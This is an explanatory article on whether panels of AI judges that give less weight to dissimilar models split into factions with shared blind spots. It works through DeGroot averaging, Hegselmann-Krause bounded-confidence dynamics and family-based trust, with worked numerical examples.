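# Do AI judges that discount dissimilar models split into factions with shared blind spots?

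## AI judges, panels and trust based on similarity

Researchers and companies use language models, often several at once, to grade essays, code, medical reports and the work of other language models. Suppose a panel has nine AI judges, three from each of three model families, where a family means the models of one developer or one base model. Each judge scores the same answer from 0 to 10, then sees the other eight scores and may change its own. If every judge gives more weight to judges that resemble it, the panel might still settle on one score. It might also split into factions, perhaps along family lines, whose members confirm one another's scores and miss the same mistakes. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with several families, similarity-based trust and many rounds, so an answer has to draw on mathematical models of how people form opinions and on separate measurements of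 how language models judge, discuss and err.

An AI judge is a language model used to score or compare pieces of work, or to say whether a claim is true. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) separates pointwise judging, where the model scores one output at a time against set criteria, from pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two. Often the judge has no reference answer to check against. AI judges are attractive because they can grade at scale. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Judges the Judge?* that human experts are reliable graders but slow and expensive. But any single model has quirks, and may favour longer answers or change its pick when two answers swap places. A panel combines the judgments of several models to try to average out these quirks.

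### How a panel reaches a verdict

The simplest panels collect independent votes. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored AI-written diagnoses without seeing one another's scores, and the researchers took the mean. The means generally agreed well with 300 scores from expert panels, though the models were consistently stricter. When the verdict is only right or wrong, a panel can take a majority vote instead. Much of this practice goes back to a 2024 proposal by Pat Verga and colleagues. As *Who judges the judges?* (2026) recounts, they pooled votes from smaller models of separate families, and the results agreed with human judgments better than one large judge did, at about a seventh of the cost.

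Weighted votes let some judges count for more. Li and colleagues trained software to predict, for each item, how likely each judge is to land close to a human expert's score. The system keeps the K judges with the best predictions and gives judge i the weight

w_i = r_i / (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K),

where r_i is that judge's predicted reliability. Suppose three judges with reliabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give scores of 8, 5 and 4. Their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the panel's score is 6.1, where a plain average would give about 5.7.

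In a panel with rounds of discussion, judges read one another's verdicts and revise their own. *SLMJury* (2026) includes such a debate among three small models. In each round, every model reads its own last judgment and those of its peers, criticises them and answers again. The debate ends when all three agree, or after five rounds, when the majority decides. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser format to find faulty steps in long chains of reasoning. The jurors first list faults independently, then argue in turns under a moderator model that reads the conversation but not the original problem. Some panels mix the methods. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 label each case separately, then an adjudicator model reads their labels and reasons and may overrule all three.

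The case for drawing judges from different model families rests on the assumption, which Wang and colleagues state explicitly, that such judges have "decorrelated blind spots". Their results do little to test it. A jury of three copies of one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working alone, by up to 12 points on the study's main accuracy score. The three copies belong to the same family, so a panel can evidently gain from repetition and discussion alone. A better score from a mixed panel is therefore weak evidence that judges from different families make different mistakes.

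### What makes another judge dissimilar

Li and colleagues use one list of weights for the whole panel, based on expected accuracy. With discounting, each judge has its own list, which gives less weight to verdicts or evidence from dissimilar judges. "Trust" here means only this weight. "Dissimilar" can mean at least three things.

- **Current verdict.** One judge gives the answer 8 and another gives it 4. Anyone who can see the scores can measure this gap.
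- **Pattern of error.** Two judges go wrong on different items over a long run of work, whatever they make of the item at hand. Measuring this takes many items with known answers.
- **Lineage.** The judges differ in descent: developer, base model, training data, and the models whose outputs went into that training. Model family is the usual rough stand-in. A judge can act on lineage only if it has the other judges' names or can recognise their style.

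Models from the same developer do not always judge alike, and one may score an answer 8 while another scores it 4. Models from rival developers can also fail on the same questions year after year. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different families. A judge that discounts other families may therefore exclude a model that makes the same errors it does, which does little harm, or keep trusting a model from its own family that shares its errors, which does more.

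The classic models of selective trust use only agents' current opinions. In Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), each agent averages only with those whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of its own, called the confidence bound. *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), classifies this as "similarity bias", along with models in which influence fades smoothly as the gap between opinions widens. In both kinds of model, an agent's identity and past accuracy have no effect on how much it influences others.

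*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) comes closer to the other two meanings of similarity. Its agents measure how far apart their beliefs are on several topics at once, so trust depends on something like a record of agreement. Weatherall and O'Connor also point out that a belief that never changes can represent a fixed identity, such as a political party. It could also represent a model family, though this extends their model, which they did not develop with AI judges in mind. The results about opinion distance would apply to judges that discount by lineage only if models from the same family gave more similar verdicts than models from different families.

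Discounting dissimilar models can be reasonable. Weatherall and O'Connor argue that reliability is hard to observe, and that anyone who trusts their own judgment has some reason to treat agreement as a sign of competence. This inference fails when two judges agree because they share a mistake.

### The DeGroot rule

The baseline for all these models has no similarity bias in it at all. DeGroot (1974) described a group whose members repeatedly revise their opinions by averaging. If x_i(t) is the score that judge i gives in round t, the next score is

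x_i(t+1) = a_i1 x_1(t) + a_i2 x_2(t) + … + a_in x_n(t).

The number a_ij is the weight that judge i gives to judge j, where j can equal i. No weight is negative, each judge's weights add up to 1, and the weights stay the same from round to round.

Suppose judge A starts at 8 and judge B at 4. A puts weight 0.75 on its own score and 0.25 on B's, while B weights the two scores equally. A's next score is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, and B's is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.

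| Round | Judge A | Judge B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6.69 | 6.63 | 0.06 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and both scores approach 6.67, which is two thirds of A's first score plus one third of B's. A has twice B's influence on the outcome because B gives A's score more weight than A gives B's.

Agreement is the normal outcome because an average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it. The highest score in the panel therefore cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall, and the two keep moving closer together as long as influence reaches everyone. Hegselmann and Krause give a sufficient condition for agreement, which is that any two agents give positive weight to at least one agent in common. That weight can be small, though agreement then takes longer.

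Judges using DeGroot's fixed weights can fail to reach consensus in two ways. If A copies B's score entirely and B copies A's, they swap 8 and 4 forever, though any weight on one's own score normally prevents this. The case that matters here is a panel in which two groups of judges each give zero weight to everyone outside their own group. Each group then reaches its own agreement, and nothing brings the two together. With fixed weights, that separation has to be built into the weights from the start. In later models, weights depend on how far apart the opinions already are, so researchers can test whether the separation arises by itself.

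Agreement under the DeGroot rule also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied agents whose first opinions scatter independently around the truth. As the group grows, its shared opinion converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. Otherwise that agent's error remains in the average. The result depends just as much on the independence assumption. If all nine judges start two points too high for the same reason, every weighted average of their scores is also two points too high.

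### Testing for a faction and a shared blind spot

A faction here is a group of judges that agree with one another across many items and still differ from the other judges after discussion. An experimenter can check both conditions.

Disagreement between the groups has to be stable, meaning that further discussion no longer narrows it. In the table above, A and B still differ after three rounds, but they are plainly converging. A snapshot after round 1 would have shown only that they were a full point apart. Testing for stability therefore requires measuring the gap over successive rounds.

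A faction also requires the same judges to side together on unrelated items, so a single split vote is not enough to show one. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a case where 19 AI judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout answers was better. Across the study, however, pairs of judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of their judgments about the answers' individual attributes, compared with 91.9% for pairs that picked the same winner. If three of nine judges dissent at random on each of two items, the chance that the same three dissent both times is 1 in 84. If the same three dissented together on essays, code and medical questions, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

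Weatherall and O'Connor make this comparison in their simulations. They record whether each agent ended up right or wrong on two unrelated problems, compute the correlation across agents, and compare it with a baseline in which trust on each problem ignores the other. They need the baseline because small groups show some correlation by chance. A study of AI judges would also need one because sibling models may already vote alike before any discussion, as a result of their common training. To show that discounting caused a faction, researchers would have to run the same judges on the same items with equal trust and find less of a split.

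Differences in how judges use a scale can also look like a faction. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found low agreement between judges scoring identical answers on a five-point scale, and suggests that they use the scale differently. If one model family always scores a point lower but ranks the answers in the same order, it is just stricter. Using pairwise choices, or subtracting each judge's average from its scores, avoids this confusion.

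A blind spot is a kind of item that a judge systematically gets wrong, and it is shared when several judges get the same items wrong. Testing for shared blind spots requires correct answers, since agreement alone doesn't show whether the judges are right. Kohli scores each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlates the judges' scores across items. Two judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would, if independent, both be wrong on 9% of items. If they are both wrong on 20%, the correlation is about 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Hard items raise the correlation for any set of judges, including humans, so a fair baseline has to account for difficulty.

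*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measures shared errors more directly. It collects 84 confident errors by one model, Decider Choice, and counts how often three language-model judges repeat them. They did so in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if errors were independent. But such a count can overstate shared blind spots. In six of the 12 errors that the paper examines closely, the "correct" label was only the average of two differing ratings, rounded up, so judges that all miss such a label may not share a blind spot.

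If the judges formed factions with shared blind spots, the panel would split into stable groups, each group would keep the same members across unrelated items, and errors would overlap more within groups than between them. Suppose one model family in the nine-judge panel misses a certain kind of bug. Its three judges give a program with that bug an 8, and the other six give it a 3. The majority is right, and a human can use the disagreement to decide where to look.

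A panel can also form a single bloc with one shared blind spot instead of splitting into factions. All nine judges give the program an 8, and neither a vote nor the spread of scores reveals a problem. This can happen without any discussion between the judges. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the actual results. Both patterns can also occur together, as when three camps disagree about style for round after round while all nine judges miss the same bug.

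Discussion can quickly bring a divided panel to agreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven judges from seven providers decide whether pieces of code were correct, first independently and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 items that stayed usable throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu had removed the judges' names and shuffled their order, so no judge could give extra weight to a model it knew was related to it.

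## How a cutoff on trust splits a group: the Hegselmann-Krause model

Under DeGroot's rule the weights never change, so two groups stay apart only if someone has already cut the links between them. Hegselmann and Krause let the weights depend on the opinions. In each round, an agent takes every opinion within the confidence bound ε of its own, including its own, and moves to their plain average. It ignores all the others. If I_i(t) is the set of agents whose opinions lie within ε of agent i's in round t, the rule is

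x_i(t+1) = (sum of x_j(t) over all j in I_i(t)) / (number of agents in I_i(t)).

All agents update their opinions at the same time, then each checks again which opinions fall within the cutoff. Two agents that influence each other in one round may therefore not do so in the next. The cutoff is sharp. With ε = 0.3, an agent gives an opinion 0.30 away as much weight as its own and ignores one 0.31 away. In other models, the weight falls gradually with distance.

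### Seven judges and three confidence bounds

Suppose seven AI judges score one answer at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and a distance of exactly ε counts as within the confidence bound. The table shows how their scores change under three different bounds until they stop changing.

| Judge | Start | ε = 0.2, round 1 | round 2 | ε = 0.3, round 1 | round 2 | ε = 0.4, round 1 | round 2 | round 3 |
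|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
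| G | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

With ε = 0.2, C and D start 0.3 apart and never influence each other. A, B and C all reach 0.20 in the first round. D, E, F and G need a second round to agree, because D and G start too far apart to count each other's scores.

With ε = 0.3, C and D are just close enough to count each other's scores. C averages 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and stays at 0.30. D averages 0.3 with the four upper scores and moves up to 0.66. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.36, which exceeds ε, so after one round they stop counting each other's scores. C and D could have connected the two camps, but each had more neighbours on its own side than on the other.

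With ε = 0.4, there are enough links across the middle to keep the panel together. D now includes B's score as well as C's in its average and falls to 0.58, while C rises to 0.38. One round later, all seven scores are within 0.26 of each other, so every judge averages all seven and reaches the same score.

The panel's mean score is 0.514 at the start and 0.516 after the split at ε = 0.3, even though no judge in the split panel has a score close to the mean. A system that reports only the mean would therefore not show that the panel had split.

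### Why a split is permanent

Three general results explain the example, and all hold when every agent has the same ε. The first is that agents never change order. If one judge scores higher than another, its window of acceptable scores is also higher, so the average of the scores in that window can't be lower.

The second is that a gap wider than ε between neighbouring opinions never closes. The groups on either side of the gap leave each other's scores out of their averages, so the lower group's averages cannot exceed its own highest score and the upper group's cannot fall below its own lowest. The gap can therefore only stay the same or grow.

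The third result is that the process stops after finitely many rounds. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) restates this in terms of the final state, where any two agents either hold the same opinion or differ by more than ε. Agents in a camp reach exact agreement once they are all within ε of each other, whereas DeGroot's agents usually only approach agreement.

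A group can reach consensus only if it starts as an unbroken chain, with each opinion within ε of the next one up. Hegselmann and Krause report that this is also sufficient for two, three or four agents. With five or more it isn't, because the chain can break later, as it did between C and D. *How long does it take to consensus in the Hegselmann-Krause model?* (Kurz, 2014) shows that when opinions start exactly ε apart, five agents agree and six split. Kurz also computed the most rounds a group can take to either agree or show a permanent gap: 2 for three agents, 5 for four, 7 for five, 9 for six and at least 12 for seven. A debate capped at five rounds could therefore stop before it is clear whether the group will agree or split, although most starting scores settle much faster.

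Wedin (2022), in *On the mathematics of the one-dimensional Hegselmann-Krause model*, describes how larger groups split when their opinions start exactly ε apart. Three agents break away at each end after every fifth round, until too few remain in the middle to divide further. For example, if nine judges start by scoring an answer 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, with ε = 1, after seven rounds they form three camps of three, near 2.7, 5 and 7.3. This looks just like a panel divided among three model families, but the rule doesn't take families into account. The camps also concern only one item, and they become factions only if something makes the same judges start close together on many items.

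### How the number of camps depends on ε

Hegselmann and Krause simulated larger groups because few exact results were available. They gave 625 agents random opinions between 0 and 1 and ran the same starting opinions with different values of the bound ε. With ε = 0.01, 38 different opinions survived. With 0.15 there were two camps, and with 0.25 everyone agreed. All three runs settled within 15 rounds. They then ran 50 random starts for each of 40 values of ε from 0.01 to 0.40, and described three phases as ε increased, from many opinions to two camps to consensus.

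In the middle phase, two camps form even though nothing in the random starting opinions favours them. The split starts at the ends of the scale. An agent at 0 has neighbours only above it and an agent at 1 only below, so both move inwards. Opinions build up a short way in from each end, and these dense clumps outweigh the sparser opinions around them. Agents near the middle, which at first stayed put because they had equal numbers on both sides, are drawn towards the closer clump. The middle empties until the two sides are more than ε apart and no longer influence each other. In one run with 50 evenly spaced opinions and ε = 0.2, this happened in round 6.

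The outcome depends on the size of ε relative to the spread of the scores. Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proves that stretching or shifting all the opinions changes nothing essential if ε is stretched by the same factor. A bound of 3 on a ten-point scale is equivalent to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a panel's first scores all fall within ε of one another, the panel agrees after one round, even if ε is small compared with the full scale.

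The value of ε at which consensus takes over also depends on the size of the group. In simulations for *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (2025), Molignini found that it was about 0.25 for 100 fully connected agents and close to 0.2 for very large groups. In networks where each agent could see only a few of the others and ε was near 0.2, adding links first helped the group agree and then, past a certain number, broke it up again.

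Hegselmann and Krause also tried asymmetric bounds, under which agents consider opinions further above their own than below. The group still agreed once the bounds were wide enough, but on a higher opinion. In this model, if judges were more willing to move towards generous scores than harsh ones, the group would drift towards leniency.

### When a wider bound breaks a consensus

Agreement does not always grow as ε increases. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) withdrew the picture of steady growth implied by the three phases two decades earlier. He wrote that the transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". In the most dramatic case, increasing ε breaks up a consensus.

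Five judges are enough for an example. They score an answer 19, 20, 40, 60 and 70 out of 100, and we apply the rule to those scores with three neighbouring bounds.

| ε | Scores after round 1 | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5, 26.3, 40.0, 56.7, 65.0 | All agree, near 41.4 |
| 21 | 26.3, 26.3, 34.8, 56.7, 65.0 | Two camps, near 29.1 and 60.8 |
| 22 | 26.3, 26.3, 34.8, 56.7, 65.0 | All agree, near 40.9 |

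With ε = 20, the middle judge averages 20, 40 and 60 and stays at 40, close enough to both sides for the panel to reach consensus. With ε = 21, it also includes the score of 19, which pulls it down to 34.75. The next judge up has moved to 56.67, so the gap between them is 21.92, which exceeds the bound, and the panel splits. With ε = 22, the first round is the same as with ε = 21, but the gap is now within the bound and the panel reaches consensus. Five is the smallest panel in which a wider bound can break a consensus. With four judges or fewer, an unbroken chain is enough for consensus, and widening ε never breaks a chain.

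Hegselmann credits Lorenz with describing the irregularity much earlier. Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, modelled a population so large that it can be treated as a distribution of opinions. As he lowered ε, consensus broke down at 0.19 into two large camps with a small one between them. At 0.174 consensus returned, and it came and went until 0.152. In that range, small groups survive between the large camps and slowly draw them together. This can take an enormous number of rounds, so a simulation that stops too early would wrongly show a lasting split.

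Wedin proved part of this for very large groups with evenly spread opinions. Such groups always reach consensus when ε is at least about 0.192 of the range, and also when it lies in an interval around one sixth. The evidence that they split between those two regions still came from simulation. Lorenz's effect appeared with 1,001 evenly spaced agents but not with 101, so a panel of AI judges is unlikely to show it in that form. The five-judge example depends instead on one judge at a critical position.

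Hegselmann's 2023 paper also gives a method for finding every irregularity of this kind. For any set of starting opinions, the outcome can change only at certain values of ε. The method finds the next such value by running the process and recording the shortest distance, in any round, between two agents more than ε apart. Raising ε to anything below that distance leaves the run unchanged. For the seven judges with ε = 0.3, the distance is the 0.36 between C and D after round 1. Every bound from 0.30 up to just under 0.36 gives the same two camps, and at 0.36 the panel agrees near 0.52 after five rounds. Hegselmann conjectured that the list of such values is always finite, and Molignini proved it.

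The method works only with exact fractions, because floating-point arithmetic rounds. When two judges' opinions lie exactly ε apart, a rounding error in the seventeenth digit decides whether each judge counts the other's opinion. Suppose D gives 0.5 instead of 0.6, with ε still at 0.3. In exact arithmetic, all seven judges agree on 0.5 after four rounds. But floating-point arithmetic makes 0.8 − 0.5 slightly larger than 0.3, so the program treats D and F as out of reach of each other. D then moves to 0.425 instead of staying at 0.5, and the panel splits four to three.

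### What this means for small panels

The panel splits into two camps when D gives 0.6 but agrees when D gives 0.5, though no other judge has changed anything. With D at 0.5, the panel also agrees when ε = 0.31, so the agreement doesn't depend on the exact tie. The change in D's score is a tenth of the scale, and an AI judge's score can easily shift that much when someone rewords the prompt or runs it again.

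Large simulations are a poor guide to panels of three to eleven judges, because small panels have wider gaps between neighbouring scores. If seven scores are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the widest gap between neighbours averages about 0.31. It averages about 0.38 for three judges and 0.24 for eleven, but only 0.01 for the 625 agents in the 2002 simulations. A bound of 0.25, which reliably brought those agents together, would leave many seven-judge panels divided before the first round. Real judges' scores may be closer together than random ones, in which case a narrow bound would be enough. Predicting whether a particular panel will split therefore requires its starting scores as well as an estimate of ε, and a fair test would repeat each run with small changes to those scores.

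The rule also needs verdicts that can be averaged, and a judge that can only answer "right" or "wrong" has no intermediate position to take. If the two answers are coded as 0 and 1, any ε below 1 restricts each judge to those that already agree with it, so no verdict ever changes. In Shu's experiment on code, by contrast, most of the seven judges' divided verdicts became unanimous after one round of discussion. For rating scales with a few fixed steps, a median may suit better than a mean. *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2026) studies agents that move to the median, or to another rank, of the opinions within their cutoff.

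A more basic objection is that the model may not describe judging at all. Hegselmann and Krause introduced it with a group of experts who have to merge their estimates of the future world population. Wedin objects that real experts have data and want the result to stay close to their own estimates. The agents in the model have no data and no such preference. They respond only to one another's current opinions, which makes them "perfect conformists", and Wedin thinks the rule fits fashions in clothing better than expert advice. The objection also applies to AI judges, because they can reread the answer they are grading in every round. The tables above would not describe an agent that kept some weight on its first score or was drawn towards the truth.

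### Meeting in pairs

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, all agents hear one another at once. In the other standard model of bounded confidence, which Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues published in 2000, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step. If their opinions differ by no more than ε, both move to the midpoint (or, in the general version, part of the way there); otherwise, both keep their opinions.

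When judges meet in pairs, the order of meetings can determine the outcome. In the seven-judge example with ε = 0.3, if C and D meet first, both move to 0.45, and the panel is still an unbroken chain. If A and C meet first, both move to 0.2. The nearest judge on the other side is then at 0.6, and the split is permanent. A debate in which judges speak two at a time could therefore reach different outcomes on the same item, even with the same judges and bound.

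*Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) compares the Hegselmann-Krause model with the pairwise version for very large groups that start with evenly spread opinions. The pairwise version needs a wider bound to reach consensus, about 0.27 rather than 0.19. It also leaves small groups of outliers at the ends of the scale and between the main camps. The number of large camps is roughly 1/(2ε) rounded down, where ε is the bound, so a bound of 0.1 gives about five.

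Meeting in pairs preserves the group's mean, because one agent's opinion rises by as much as the other's falls. If the seven judges reached agreement this way, they would agree on their starting average of 0.514. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.4, they settled at 0.521. The difference is small here, but when the starting opinions are lopsided, that rule's simultaneous updating can move the average as well as narrow the spread.

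### Mixing open-minded and closed-minded agents

So far every agent has had the same bound, but judges built on different models probably wouldn't. Unequal bounds can help a group agree. Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, simulated 300 agents under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, half with ε = 0.11 and half with ε = 0.19. They reached consensus, but the agents split when all 300 had the narrower bound and also when all 300 had the wider one. The same effect appeared when agents met in pairs, with 1,000 agents and bounds of 0.11 and 0.22.

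Lorenz explains this by the different roles that open-minded and closed-minded agents play in the pairwise runs. Open-minded agents in the centre soon join one of the big camps on either side. Closed-minded agents stay in the centre longer, because the camps' opinions are too far from their own to influence them, and they maintain a small cluster there. The open-minded agents can still take that cluster into account, and they slowly pull the closed-minded ones in from both sides.

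The resulting consensus can lie near an extreme of the opinion scale. In one of Lorenz's runs, only five of the 50 agents were open-minded, and the whole group ended up agreeing near the end of the scale opposite to where those five had started. When he kept the same starting opinions but made a different five agents open-minded, the group split into two closed-minded camps with the open-minded agents between them, and opinions stopped changing. *When open mindedness hinders consensus* (2020), a later study of much larger groups with mixed bounds, found that consensus can vanish and return there too as the bounds change.

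One open-minded judge can end up alone in the same way in the seven-judge panel. Suppose D has a bound of 0.6 and the other six have a bound of 0.2. D can take every score into account, so in the first round it moves to the overall average, 0.51. Its score is then outside the bounds of all the other judges. The lower three settle at 0.20 and the upper three at 0.77, while D drifts towards 0.48 and stays there alone. It still averages everyone's scores but no longer affects any of them.

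## Gradual discounts and fixed trust between model families

Every lasting split in the Hegselmann-Krause model arises because judges give some opinions no weight. Real judges might instead give distant scores a little weight, or weigh each score by the model family it came from, regardless of its value. Such judges usually agree eventually, but this can take so long that a panel stopped after a few rounds looks split.

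### Weights that never reach zero

A simple replacement for the cutoff is a weight that falls exponentially with distance. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight proportional to exp(−γd) for an opinion at distance d, where γ sets how steeply trust falls. With γ = 0, all opinions count equally. With γ = 10, a score 0.1 away counts 37% as much as the judge's own, and a score 0.55 away counts 0.4% as much. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) describes an S-shaped curve instead, with one number for the width of the trusted range and another for the sharpness of its edge. The curve is almost the Hegselmann-Krause cutoff when the edge is very sharp, and almost DeGroot's constant trust when it is very blunt.

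In the seven-judge panel with ε = 0.2, three judges settled at 0.20 and four at 0.75, leaving a permanent gap of 0.55. If the same judges then switch to exponential weights with γ = 10, the gap narrows to 0.52 after five rounds, 0.49 after ten and 0.39 after twenty. It then closes quickly, because the camps give each other more weight as they move closer. The gap is 0.06 after thirty rounds and below 0.01 after 32. Steeper discounts close the gap much more slowly. It falls below 0.01 in three rounds with γ = 2 and in about 2,900 with γ = 20.

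Motsch and Tadmor (2013), in *Heterophilious Dynamics Enhances Consensus*, give a general argument for why judges must come to agree. Suppose each of seven judges gives every member of the panel, itself included, at least 1% of its weight. Any two judges then share at least 7% of their weight, which contributes the same amount to both of their new scores. The remaining weight can make those scores differ by at most 93% of the panel's current spread. So the spread shrinks by at least 7% each round, and after fifty rounds at most 2.7% of the original spread is left.

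In general, if η is the smallest amount of weight that any two judges have in common, then

new spread ≤ (1 − η) × old spread.

The argument also works when weights depend on distance. Averaging never widens the spread of scores, so no two judges are ever further apart than the highest and lowest scores were at the start. If the weight at that starting distance is above zero, and no smaller distance has a lower weight, then no weight in any later round falls below it.

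The outcome therefore depends on whether the weight reaches zero, and a smooth curve can reach zero too. *Emergent structures in coupled opinion and network dynamics* (2026) considers weights that fall continuously to zero at some radius R and stay at zero beyond it. On a fixed network, these weights can leave separate camps more than R apart, just as a sharp cutoff can.

Motsch and Tadmor construct a case in which five agents stay linked forever but never agree. The weight falls smoothly to zero at distance 1. One agent sits at 0, two approach 1, and two approach −1. The inner agent of each pair always stays slightly less than 1 from the middle agent, so they remain linked, but the pull between them fades too fast to bring them together. This requires exact starting opinions, so it shows that permanent links don't mathematically guarantee agreement, but it is unlikely to happen in a panel.

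### Rare contact and random change

Abelson found in 1964 that agreement follows even when influence weakens with distance. He asked "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions observed in real communities. One answer was a cutoff beyond which influence stops. In *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016) tested how much this answer depends on the cutoff being perfectly strict.

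In their version, an agent decides at random in each round whether to count another agent's opinion. The probability at distance d is

P = the larger of β and (1 − d/ε)^(1/f) if d ≤ ε, and P = β if d > ε.

The number f controls how quickly acceptance falls within the bound, and β is the chance of counting an opinion however distant it is. With β = 0 and f infinitely large, this is the Hegselmann-Krause rule, which split 1,000 agents into several camps when the bound ε was below about 0.23. Raising β to just 0.001 brought all the agents to consensus, even with very narrow bounds.

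Such agreement can be extremely slow. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues also ran 20 simulations in which the chance of contact had no minimum and fell steeply across the whole scale. All 20 reached consensus, after about 30,000 rounds on average. In an ordinary run of 5,000 rounds, the same settings seemed to produce lasting diversity.

A panel of AI judges would stop long before that. With the same camps of three and four judges, ε = 0.2 and β = 0.001, each round offers 24 chances for a judge to count a score from the other camp. The first such contact comes after about 42 rounds on average, and the chance of any contact in a five-round debate is about 11%. One contact also has little effect. If a judge at 0.20 counts one score of 0.75, it moves to 0.34, and in the next round, averaging with the other two judges in its camp brings all three to 0.25.

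Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues then gave every agent a 10% chance, after each round, of switching to an opinion drawn at random from the whole scale. Camps now lasted even with β = 0.001. Each camp kept losing members to these random switches and gaining agents whose new opinions were close to the camp's, and if a camp disappeared, another formed. Camps emerged even when all the agents began with the same opinion. With a 50% chance of switching, social influence was too weak to hold any camp together.

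The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues point to earlier work in which agents received small random nudges instead of new opinions, and whole camps drifted until they merged and the population agreed. If an AI judge's score only wobbles a little between runs, the noise resembles these nudges. Replacing an opinion would be more like swapping the judge for a fresh one that has not seen the discussion. The simulated camps need many members to stay stable under replacement. In a seven-judge panel, a camp of three would lose a member about every three rounds at the 10% rate, so it could easily vanish by chance.

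### Giving distant opinions more weight

Motsch and Tadmor found that trusting similar agents more hinders consensus, though it might seem to help a panel of judges build one step by step by bringing nearby judges into agreement. In their model, agents ignored opinions more than 1 away from their own and gave those between about 0.71 and 1 away a different weight from closer ones. The 100 agents started with opinions evenly spread from 0 to 10.

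| Weight of far opinions relative to near ones | Final number of camps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

When near opinions count as much as far ones, agents quickly form clusters and stop influencing anyone outside them. *Consensus Convergence with Stochastic Effects* (2015) calculates that these clusters form about 2.3 apart on average, well beyond the distance of 1 within which agents can influence each other. When far opinions count ten times as much as near ones, agents gather in small groups only about 0.7 apart, so the groups can still influence one another. In Motsch and Tadmor's run, they merged one after another until everyone agreed. The 2015 paper notes that this isn't guaranteed, because groups can merge into larger ones that are too far apart to influence each other.

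This idea can change the outcome for the seven judges with ε = 0.3, who split into camps at 0.23 and 0.73. If each judge gives double weight to scores between 0.21 and 0.3 away from its own, C and D, the two judges in the middle, pull each other hard enough to stay in contact, and the whole panel agrees on 0.53 after six rounds. But if those scores count ten times as much, C jumps from 0.30 to 0.51 in one round, out of reach of A and B, and the panel splits two to five. Such jumps were less of a danger for Motsch and Tadmor's agents, which moved in small steps. In a debate with a few large revisions, a moderate preference for distant views looks safer than a strong one.

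### Fixed trust between families

Discounting by family is simpler to analyse, because the weights don't change when the scores do. Suppose two equally large families of judges score an answer. Each judge gives a share c of its weight to the other family and 1 − c to its own, spread evenly within each family. If A and B are the families' average scores, then after one round

new A = (1 − c)A + cB, and new B = cA + (1 − c)B.

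Subtracting one from the other gives

new gap = (1 − 2c) × old gap.

With c = 0.5, judges ignore family and the gap closes in one round. With c = 0, the gap never closes. With c = 0.05, each round removes a tenth of the gap, so 73% of it remains after three rounds, 59% after five and 12% after twenty. If the families start at 8 and 4, they are still 2.9 points apart after three rounds. The judges within each family already agree exactly by then, so the panel looks like two settled factions although it is moving toward consensus.

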